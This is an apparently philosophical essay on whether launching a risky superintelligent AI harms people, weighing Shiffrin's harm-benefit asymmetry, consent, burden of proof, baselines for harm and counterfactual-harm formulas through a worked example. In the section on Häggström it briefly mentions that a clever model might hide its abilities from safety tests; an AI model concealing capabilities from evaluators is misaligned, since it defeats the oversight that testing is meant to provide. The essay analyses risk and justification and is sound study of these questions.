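Under Shiffrin's rule, one may generally inflict a lesser harm on someone to spare them a greater one, but not to give them a pure benefit, meaning a benefit that doesn't come from preventing a harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a set of notes for a philosophy of law course, illustrates this with a man whose arm someone burns without his consent. This is permissible if it saves his face from burning, but much less clearly permissible if it makes his face staggeringly attractive.

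In Shiffrin's best-known case, a man called Wealthy wants to give away some of his money and can do so only by dropping gold bricks from a hot-air balloon. A brick breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who would not have got the brick if it hadn't hit him. Unlucky may well be better off overall. Shiffrin still thinks he should be able to claim damages, although someone whose rescuer breaks their arm should not.

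The launch may be more like the rescue or the gold, depending on whether longer life relieves a harm or only adds a benefit. If ageing is a harm, the developer is offering relief from it. Shiffrin's account supports the view that ageing is a harm, since it counts illness and most deaths as harms however common they are. The historical account supports it too. A critic who uses the historical account to argue that delay doesn't harm Ana therefore has to admit that a successful launch would spare her a harm.

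But the rule allows only a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, and death at 33 is surely worse for Ana than death at 73. So the developer has to weigh a 5% chance of death this month against the near certainty of growing old and dying in about 40 years. It also has to count postponing death as preventing it, because Ana still dies in the 60-year case. And a rescuer breaks an arm because there is no gentler way to save the person in time, whereas Ana is not in immediate danger. If five years of safety work cut the risk to 1%, she could expect to live slightly longer by waiting than with a launch now.

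The comparison with rescue fits much better for a man who has a year to live and would almost certainly die during the wait. But a launch that might save him also endangers Ana, who could have waited. Shiffrin's rule allows us to injure people for their own protection, but it doesn't allow us to endanger Ana for his sake.

If longer life is a pure benefit, the developer is in Wealthy's position. Someone might see it that way because they think life beyond about 70 adds little. Bostrom rejects that view and cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to live, but it doesn't settle whether someone who dies at 80 suffers a harm or only misses a benefit, and Shiffrin's rule depends on that.

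On this reading, the developer needs consent, and anyone it injures should be able to claim damages. Damages can't be paid after a disaster that kills the claimants and destroys the company, so the developer would have to get consent beforehand.

The launch would probably both prevent harms and provide benefits that go beyond preventing harm. A cure for cancer prevents a harm, while a life ten times as good as today's, which Bostrom also considers, would largely be an added benefit for people who are already comfortable. Under Shiffrin's rule, a developer could cite the cures in its defence but not the added benefit. A restricted medical system that brought most of the cures at a lower risk would therefore be much easier to justify than a general-purpose one.

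It is unclear how far we can rely on the rule. The MIT notes point out that Wealthy risks killing someone, which would be wrong even if every brick missed. Perhaps people object to that risk. If so, the story is poor evidence for a difference between harms and benefits, though it is a closer match for the launch.

The notes also suggest that people may simply mind a loss from their present position more than they value an equal gain. That alone would not rule out the launch. Ana has a 5% chance of losing 40 years (an expected loss of 2 years) and a 95% chance of gaining 20 (an expected gain of 19). If the alternative is no launch at all, the launch stays worthwhile for her until a year lost counts 9.5 times as much as a year gained.

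Shiffrin accepts that, under her rule, all parents owe their children something, because parents give children life, which is a pure benefit, along with some pain and illness to which no child consented. She thinks this helps to explain why the law makes parents pay child support. Some readers will be more confident that ordinary parents owe no damages than that her argument is right. A narrower rule against imposing serious risks of death without consent would avoid this problem and still apply to the launch.

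Perry doubts that harm takes priority over missed benefits just because it is harm. He thinks certain evils, such as illness, take priority whether or not they involve harm. He attributes much of the remaining difference to our thinking it worse to act than to fail to act. If he is right, cancer patients have a claim on our concern even if a delay doesn't harm them, but the developer still has something special to justify because it would be the one acting.

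### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) argues that developers must justify the risk, without relying on a theory of harm. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

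Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He notes that the risk of releasing an AI model is unknown, that far more is at stake on both sides, and that the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint.

He seems right about the unknown risk and the failure to ask. The difference in stakes is less clear, because the possible gains grow along with the dangers. A passenger with 40 years left to live who accepts the jump gives up about 210,000 expected minutes of life to save five minutes. Ana would give up 2 expected years of life to gain 19. The taxi case shows why the driver has to ask, but it is weak evidence that people would turn down a much better offer.

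Häggström would not accept the 5% in Ana's case either. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. He grants that others can contest this, but thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. He says little about why the burden of proof falls on them. The taxi example suggests some reasons, since the driver is the one proposing to do something dangerous, and he would be risking other people's lives.

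When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Häggström argues that today's safety tests can't supply the proof he asks for. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a clever model might hide its abilities, and testers have to use the model before they know it is safe. If he is right, putting the burden on developers amounts to a ban until someone invents better tests. He would welcome that, since he thinks developers should stop. People who believe a ban would lead to more deaths will ask why the uncertainty should count against only one side.

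The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström also warns against applying such a figure to each release, because the risks add up. If GPT-5 may carry a 2% risk, so may GPT-6 and every new version of Claude or Gemini, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten releases and just under 50% after 35. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would mean limiting the risk of each to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

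If developers build their models in similar ways, the risks may not be independent, and in that case a run of safe releases gives some reassurance about the next one. Even so, a company that justifies the risk from its own next model has not justified the risk from the other 34 in the calculation, and nobody in particular has to justify the total.

### Asking eight billion people

A surgeon can justify risking a patient's life by getting the patient's permission. Häggström discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection to justifying large engineering projects the same way. Informed consent in medicine includes the right to refuse. If everyone affected by an engineering project had that right, any one person could stop it, and hardly any large project would go ahead. If they don't have it, Hansson thinks we should not call the procedure informed consent, because some people will face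 the consequences without having agreed to them.

If each of the 8 billion people at risk could veto a launch, in practice no launch would happen. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. A unanimity rule also favors whatever happens when people fail to agree, which in this case is delay. A woman with terminal cancer might want to veto the delay, but she can't if the rule only requires everyone's consent to a launch.

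Hansson also objects that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they may have wanted a say in drawing it up. If Ana were asked to choose between a launch today and no launch ever, she might well pick today. But that choice would leave out the launch in 2.3 years, which was the best option for her if safety work went well.

Häggström's remedy is collective consent, given through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he explains that he asks only for a solid majority because requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition.

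A majority vote doesn't satisfy Hansson's definition, because people who are outvoted still face the danger. But most of us accept that a democracy may take some serious risks on behalf of citizens who voted against them, such as going to war. Who could hold a vote on AI is less clear. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an American election would leave out nearly everyone at risk, and no institution has the authority to poll the rest. Children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote in any country.

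Developers might appeal instead to hypothetical consent, which is what people would say if asked. The MIT notes raise this as a rival explanation of Shiffrin's cases, since most people would accept a broken arm to stay alive and fewer would accept one for gold. Shiffrin replies that guesses about consent are less reliable when a benefit is at stake, because people differ more in which benefits they want. Guesses about AI differ too. Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that most people would have reason to accept a 5% risk, while Häggström expects most of them to refuse 1%. A surgeon relies on hypothetical consent when the patient is unconscious, but a developer can ask Ana what she thinks.

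### What a developer would have to show

A developer that can't get everyone's permission may still owe everyone a good argument. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He worked on AI alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning over its leadership and decision-making. His principle applies to risks, so developers bear this burden whether or not anyone has yet suffered harm, and whichever baseline we prefer.

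Saunders wants the developer to write down the case for going ahead. The developer should include the costs and risks to the rest of society, examine the benefits as rigorously as the dangers, and have independent reviewers check the case for bias. The benefits must also exceed the costs by a wide margin, in case the calculations are wrong. He says a ratio of 1.1 to 1 would not be enough, but perhaps 10 to 1 could be.

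By that standard, Ana's launch narrowly fails, since her expected gain is 9.5 times her expected loss. The ratio is also sensitive to the risk estimate. If the true risk were 10%, her expected gain would be 18 years and her expected loss 4, so the ratio would fall to 4.5. Saunders would probably reject the launch on other grounds too. Discussing the first nuclear test, he says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom was likely too high.

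His principle needs a baseline in one place, because a net benefit is relative to some alternative. The launch gives Ana 17 more years than she would have if nobody ever launched, but about six weeks fewer than she would have with a launch five years later. Saunders advises developers in a race to seriously attempt the alternatives, including negotiation, which suggests that he would not let them compare the launch only with never launching.

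He also ranks kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof that disaster is impossible would be best, but he thinks it unattainable for AI. He ranks next a solid theory of how the technology works, a safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, and extensive tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour and fail. He puts cases where developers have patched a system's dangerous behaviour without understanding it near the bottom. He ranks "vibes" last, meaning that people who have tried the system for a while think it is probably fine.

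Critics of AI companies disagree about even the standard example of good evidence. Before the nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders believes that their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, and could imagine accepting the test on that basis. Häggström quotes the physicists' report, which he dates to 1946, where they still called further work on the question "highly desirable". If two critics disagree about whether the physicists had done enough, developers and regulators are unlikely to agree on what counts as overwhelming evidence about an AI system, because nobody understands such a system as well as a bomb.

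Saunders would also have developers make their case to the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, including legislatures, the public and people in other countries. At the least, he thinks someone without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision. He doesn't think the fear of leaks to enemies should always rule out wider consultation, because a company can ask about hypothetical cases before it has a real one.

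Saunders recalls that while OpenAI was drafting its first safety framework, a senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a system in the most dangerous category. He and several colleagues pressed OpenAI to promise not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed. But the chief executive still mainly judged whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the internal advisers. Anthropic's rules now require it, in some circumstances, to weigh the expected benefits of continuing against the risks, though its own officers, board and trust still approve the result. At both companies, the people exposed to the risk do not decide whether the reasons for taking it are good enough.

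### People who are dying now

Saunders says he fears the harms of action more than the harms of inaction, and that this is appropriate when failures are unrecoverable. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites are unrecoverable too. Bostrom argues against a ban on the grounds that developing AI and not developing it are both dangerous, so people who want a ban should have to justify it. They would have to justify it above all to the old and the seriously ill, who can't wait for a safer launch.

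Many of the people with the least time left to live are also poor. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years but doesn't close it. Voters in a rich country could therefore vote for a delay that badly harms people abroad, who would have no more say in it than Ana has in the launch. Anyone who criticises developers for not asking the world's permission has reason to be uneasy about such a vote.

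Suppose a government orders a five-year delay, and safety work in that time cuts the risk that the launch kills everyone from 5% to 1%. The expected number of deaths from the launch falls by 4% of 8 billion, or 320 million. At today's rate, about 310 million people die during the wait. The comparison is rough, because a launch would not have saved all of those people and many of them had few years left. Still, the numbers are close enough that the government can't justify the delay just by calling it the cautious option.

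The government must justify the delay even if the historical account is right and the delay harms none of these patients. It is using force against a developer, which always requires justification, and it has duties to its citizens' health that a private company lacks. It owes the patients evidence that the wait is worth it. In Bostrom's timing model, a delay improves Ana's prospects in the 60-year case only if safety work cuts the 5% risk by more than about 13% a year.

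I think the developer has a heavier burden of justification than a government that delays a launch, because a failed launch kills people who never agreed to it and leaves nobody to correct the mistake. A government can lift a delay if the safety work stalls, or exempt medical systems from the start. Bostrom warns that a pause might become a permanent ban, and a government needs a better reason each year it extends a pause. If it ordered a delay and then neglected the safety work, it could not justify the delay to the families of the people who died waiting.

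## Can a baseline be chosen without deciding the answer in advance?

Developers and critics both have an incentive to choose a baseline that favors their side. A developer that wants to launch an AI system can compare the launch with a world where nobody ever builds such a system, while a critic can compare it with a safer launch a few years later. If each may pick the baseline that suits them, asking whether the launch harms Ana adds nothing to their existing argument. They need a rule for choosing the baseline that both could accept before they know what it implies about AI.

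### Doing nothing to Ana

Immerman looks for such a rule in cases about doctors, dogs and a basketball coach. He first concludes that a good baseline holds external factors constant. A factor is external to an act if the act didn't cause it and it would have been there anyway. In Slow Decline, the disease is external to the treatment, but a second illness caused by the treatment would not be. Ageing is external to a launch, so Ana's baseline should include it, as the 40-year figure does. A project that a rival began for its own reasons is also external. If the rival began it only because the developer had entered the race, it is more like the second illness, at least when we are judging the decision to enter.

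The second lesson is that a baseline should replace the act with something neutral. Immerman draws this from the case of Knight choking Phil instead of dismembering him. It also rules out a comparison with an act of great generosity, which would make helping someone less look like harming them. The obvious definition of "neutral" is "neither harming nor helping", which is circular. Immerman thinks this circularity is acceptable in a condition that accounts of harm must meet, but he also wants a description of neutrality that doesn't mention harm.

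Immerman compares the act with doing nothing to the person. If Knight had done nothing to Phil, Phil would have been fine, so the choking harms him. Immerman finds support in the way people talk. A police officer accused of harming someone can deny it by saying "I didn't do anything to him", but "I was just doing what I was supposed to" sounds like an excuse for a harm.

For a developer, the result depends heavily on how long it does nothing in the baseline. Immerman specifies that the idle period is the period of the act. If the launch takes a day, then in the baseline the company does nothing to Ana that day and may launch the next. Suppose safety work is lowering the risk at a rate that would take it from 5% to 1% in five years. A day's delay then adds about half a day to her expected life, so launching today harms her very slightly. But if the act is building and running such systems,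 which takes decades, Ana has her 40 years in the baseline (provided nobody else launches), and the company benefits her by 17 years. The account gives no rule for where one act ends and the next begins, which was also the problem with Marta's 20 small losses.

It is also unclear what counts as doing something *to* Ana. A company that shelves its own system does nothing to her, so it doesn't harm her. A government that bans a launch certainly does something to the developer, but it may not be doing anything to Ana. Immerman grants that nearly everything people do affects others a little, since even breathing uses up air in a shared room. He leaves open whether "doing nothing" means doing virtually nothing or neither harming nor benefiting. A ban that takes 17 expected years from Ana is surely more than virtually nothing, so on the first reading it harms her. On the second reading, we have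 to know whether the ban harms her before we can apply the test.

Immerman's rule has the advantage of not depending on anyone's view of AI. But it gives inaction a special status, which some people in this debate reject. Immerman defends that status with the case of someone who ignores a niece in their care while she drowns. He says this is dreadful, but that drowning her would be worse. Many people will agree, though Andreessen denies something very similar when he calls preventable deaths "a form of murder".

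### When duties set the baseline

A moralised baseline has a clear advantage over the ordinary counterfactual test because it can count neglect as a harm even when the alternative was worse. Immerman imagines a man who neglects his dog and would otherwise have abused it. The ordinary test counts the neglect as a benefit to the dog, but it is a harm compared with what the man owed the dog. Similarly, if a company tests a model carelessly and would otherwise not have tested it at all, the ordinary test counts the careless testing as a benefit, even if the company owed people careful testing.

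The drawback is that defining harm as falling short of our duties is circular if one of those duties is to avoid harming people. A critic argues in a circle by saying that the developer ought not to launch because the launch would harm people, and then measuring harm by what the developer ought to do. So does a defender who says that the launch harms nobody because the company was entitled to go ahead.

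The circle disappears when the duty has another source, such as a promise or a contract. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, describes going away and leaving his plants with a friend, who forgets to water them, so they die. The Queen of England didn't water them either, and a local builder failed to put up a gutter that would have brought them rain. Any of the three could have saved the plants, but only the friend seems to have harmed him. A developer that broke a promise to pause at a certain level of danger could likewise be compared with one that kept it, though this baseline would cover only what the developer had promised.

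### Harmed compared with what?

Northcott thinks that claims about causes contain a hidden contrast, and that their full form is "c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*". On his definition, which doesn't include duties, a person is harmed if such a claim is true and e leaves them worse off than e\* would have. When the friend forgets to water the plants, the natural contrast is with her watering them, because she had agreed to. Nobody expected the Queen to water them, so that contrast doesn't come to mind.

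On this view, one event can harm a person relative to one contrast and not relative to another. Socrates was harmed by sipping hemlock rather than wine, but not by sipping hemlock rather than guzzling it. Similarly, Ana loses six weeks if the launch happens today rather than in five years, but gains 17 years if it happens today rather than never. Northcott holds that there is no fact about harm until someone specifies the contrasts, and that once they do, the answer is objective. He names Norcross's contextualist theory, which also makes harm relative to contrasts, as the nearest earlier view.

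One worry is that everyone is harmed compared with some better world, even a science-fiction world without ageing or disease. Northcott accepts this whenever the contrast is relevant, and adds that context determines which alternatives are realistic. Oddly, whether the absence of such a world harms someone can then depend on how remote that world is. In 1950, a world without ageing was too remote for anyone to say that its absence harmed Ana's grandparents. But if a launch that might bring about that world is imminent, the world becomes a natural contrast, and banning the launch can harm Ana relative to it.

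People also disagree about which contrast is natural. Northcott cites evidence that we tend to see whatever is rare, morally notable or malfunctioning as a cause, and treat the rest as background. Someone who works at a company that releases a model every few months may see a pause as the unusual event that needs explaining. To most other people, the unusual event is a company exposing everyone to a 5% chance of death. Northcott's account explains why these groups misunderstand each other and would help them state their disagreement, but it doesn't establish which contrast is right.

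Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, tries to get more guidance from the situation itself. He thinks the counterfactual account goes wrong because it evaluates every act by the same criterion. In his view, situations raise prudential questions (about what is good for the person concerned), and only some acts are relevant alternatives for answering them. This could rule out some self-serving comparisons, such as Knight's. But a launch raises several questions about Ana's good. The alternative is no launch if the question is whether she will outlive her natural span, but the alternatives include a launch in 2.3 years if the question is when she would best face the danger.

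### One baseline for harm, another for damages

Perry avoids choosing one baseline for every purpose by judging harm historically but compensation often counterfactually. Suppose someone wrongfully burns down a house that a fire started by lightning would have destroyed moments later. In such cases, courts have generally awarded the owner nothing, or only compensation for the few moments of possession she lost. They follow the principle Lord Blackburn stated in 1880, that damages should put injured people in the position they would have been in without the wrong.

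The idea of compensation doesn't require this principle. Perry points out that the law could instead aim to restore people to their earlier position. He also rejects the argument that full payment would be a windfall for the owner, since not paying would equally be a windfall for the arsonist. He defends the principle by arguing that money can't undo the past, so courts may fairly consider how much worse off the wrong left the owner. He says he is "by no means satisfied" with this answer, and he treats it as one consideration among several. As in *Kingston*, it may be outweighed when the second fire was also somebody's wrongdoing.

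Marta's case shows how this might work for AI. Suppose a company unlawfully copied her pictures to build its image tool, and her yearly income fell from £40,000 to £32,000, a loss of £8,000 a year. If other companies' lawful tools would have reduced her income to £35,000 anyway, she would get £3,000 a year under the counterfactual rule. If those tools were unlawful too, she has a good argument for the full £8,000.

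A separate question is whether benefits can offset a harm. Perry thinks that Feinberg's taxi driver should pay for the passenger's broken leg, even though the accident kept the passenger off a doomed plane, because the benefit was a coincidence. He concedes that someone could respectably argue the opposite. An AI developer would have a stronger case than the driver. If its system designs one drug that damages Ana's kidneys and others that add ten years to her life, the extra years are no coincidence, because the developer built the system to provide such benefits. Perry's reason for not counting the benefit against the harm therefore wouldn't apply.

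His division of labour makes sense for claims brought to court after an injury. It helps much less with the decision to launch, because there are no damages to assess at that point, and none will ever be assessed if the launch goes badly enough.

### Giving up the word

Ben Bradley, whose golf-club case is a serious problem for the counterfactual account of harm, thinks we should stop looking for the right account. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote his verdict that "the notion of harm is a Frankensteinian jumble", which he would replace with "more well-behaved notions". The two problems he finds most serious are pre-emption and the difference between harming and failing to benefit, which also matter most in arguments about rivals and bans.

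We could describe Ana's situation without the word "harm" by stating her chance of dying at once, how long she could expect to live under each alternative, and that nobody has asked her. A person could decide what to think of the launch from those facts alone, and many arguments about AI would be clearer if people stuck to facts like these.

The word "harm" is harder to drop from the law. Beckers and colleagues counted over 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, and the European Commission had noted that stakeholders wanted a definition. An official applying a statute about harm needs some way to decide what counts.

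Some philosophers raise a similar doubt with a more technical argument. The counterfactual account implies that which events harm a person depends only on how well off the person would be if each possible event happened and if it didn't. These philosophers argue that no account based only on these facts can succeed, however it uses them.

A case from Beckers and colleagues supports them when compared with Robin's golf clubs. Batman nearly gives a waiter a tip but keeps the money. The causes and the levels of well-being can be the same in both cases. Yet an American waiter, who depends on tips and nearly always gets them, seems to be harmed, while Robin doesn't. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the waiter doesn't seem to be harmed either. If expectations make the difference, whether a ban harms Ana may depend on whether people were counting on the launch. A developer could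 then make a ban more harmful by announcing its plans early.

Northcott argues that verdicts like these, about cases of pre-emption, vary with how the case is framed. In one case, you return an unused drinks coupon to a hotel's reception, and the receptionist gives it to a guest, who gets ill from the drink. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons, and most people say that you didn't harm the guest. In a case from Hanser, a loan shark breaks a man's legs just as some thugs arrive to do the same, and most people say the loan shark harmed him. Northcott argues that the two cases have the same structure. That may be too quick, since breaking legs differs from returning a coupon in more than framing. But anyone who chooses a baseline because it matches our verdicts is relying on evidence of uneven quality.

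### A definition with a blank to fill in

To build systems that avoid harm, computer scientists need a definition of harm precise enough for a program to use. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a system that maximises survival would rate them equally. But Treatment 1 kills no one, while 10% of patients given Treatment 2 die from it when they would have survived untreated.

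To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare an action a with a default action ā. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm that a causes when its outcome is y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

The sum runs over each outcome y\* that the default might have produced. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, and U measures how well off the person is. Taking the larger of zero and the difference means only losses count. Swapping the two U terms gives the benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

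For Ana, let U be years of life and let the default be that nobody launches, which gives her 40 years:

expected harm = 0.05 × (40 − 0) = 2 years

expected benefit = 0.95 × (60 − 40) = 19 years

The difference is again 17 years. A decision-maker who cares only about expected utility considers this difference and ignores the benefits and harms that make it up. A harm-averse one maximises U − λh, where λ is the extra weight on harm (h). The launch is then worth 57 − 2λ and no launch is worth 40, so the two are equal when λ = 8.5. Adding the ordinary weight of 1 gives the same break-even ratio as before, 9.5.

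Richens and colleagues used the method with weights of 10 and 100 to choose a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, because medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. They found that a dose slightly lower than the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the benefit. At a weight of 10, Ana's launch would be worth 37 years, so a decision-maker that cautious would reject it.

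The calculation assumes that everyone has 40 years left without a launch and 60 after a successful one. If remaining years vary between people, the same averages can involve much more harm. Suppose half the population would live 20 more years without a launch and 80 after a successful one, while the other half would live 60 more years without a launch and 40 after a successful one. The averages are still 40 and 60, but half the population now loses 20 years even if the launch succeeds. The expected harm rises from 2 years to 11.5 and the expected benefit from 19 to 28.5. The difference is still 17 years, but the launch stops being worthwhile when λ exceeds about 1.5.

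### Changing the default

Now keep Ana's original numbers and make the launch the default instead:

| Default | Launching | Not launching | Harm-averse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 2 years of harm, 19 of benefit | no harm or benefit | launch only if λ is below 8.5 |
| The launch goes ahead | no harm or benefit | 19 years of harm, 2 of benefit | launch, whatever the value of λ |

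Ana and the technology are the same in every row, so the choice of default largely determines which side needs the stronger reasons. In the first row, aversion to harm is a reason for caution about launching, and in the second, about stopping. If the default is a safer launch in five years, launching now does slightly more harm than benefit, so a harm-averse decision-maker would wait.

Richens and colleagues say that their definition of harm doesn't determine which default to use, just as the definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine whether to compare a drug with a placebo or with another drug. They call the freedom to choose "a feature rather than a fault". If a friend decides not to give you golf clubs, the default is that you don't get them, but if a shop assistant withholds clubs you have paid for, the default is that you do. Custom or law provides the default in such cases,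 but neither provides one for the first launch of a superintelligence.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if it leaves them below that level, and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They give no general method for choosing the level. It need not be what any particular action would have produced, so we could set it at the person's well-being before the event. The definition would then be a version of the causal historical account.

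They apply it to a self-driving car that will crash into a stationary car on a motorway in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence instead, injuring him less badly than the crash would have. If the fence and the crash were the only options, the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and he would have swerved to safety. If we add that option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. So people can agree on the default and still disagree about which options to include. A developer that lists only "we launch" and "our rival launches" has left out any safer third option, like the alert in Bob's case.

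Richens and colleagues object that too many acts count as harm under this definition. In one of their cases, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve then robs him, which she would not have done if he had been holding a club. The robbery counts as a harm only if the default is set above Bob's condition after it, but then the definition implies that Alice harmed him too. Similarly, a company that kept a cure to itself could count as harming everyone the disease killed.

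### What later researchers have compared

Later researchers have mostly used these ideas where the comparison is fairly easy to choose. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) is about systems that suggest possible answers to a human expert. It counts a harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system's help. The user sets a limit, and the method looks for settings that keep the average harm below it.

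*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm without a fixed default. It compares two actions and measures the proportion of people who would do worse under the one with better average results. For Ana's launch, compared with no launch ever, that proportion is 5% if we treat it as her chance of being worse off. The definition covers only harm done by the action that is better on average, so it wouldn't count what Ana would lose under a permanent ban.

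Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an outsider can learn from an AI system's behaviour about the harm its own internal model predicts. They assume that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision, and they find that the behaviour narrows the possibilities without settling the matter. In the example of the two treatments, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment. From those rates alone, the proportion killed by a treatment who would otherwise have lived could be anything from 0 to 20%. (The formula printed in the paper gives 30% to 50%, which must be a slip, since only 20% of treated patients die.)

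Even this range depends on knowing how patients do without treatment. A hospital can find that out from a trial, and it can test its doctors alone before it buys a system to help them. But nobody can run a trial to find out how the next 40 years would go without superintelligence.
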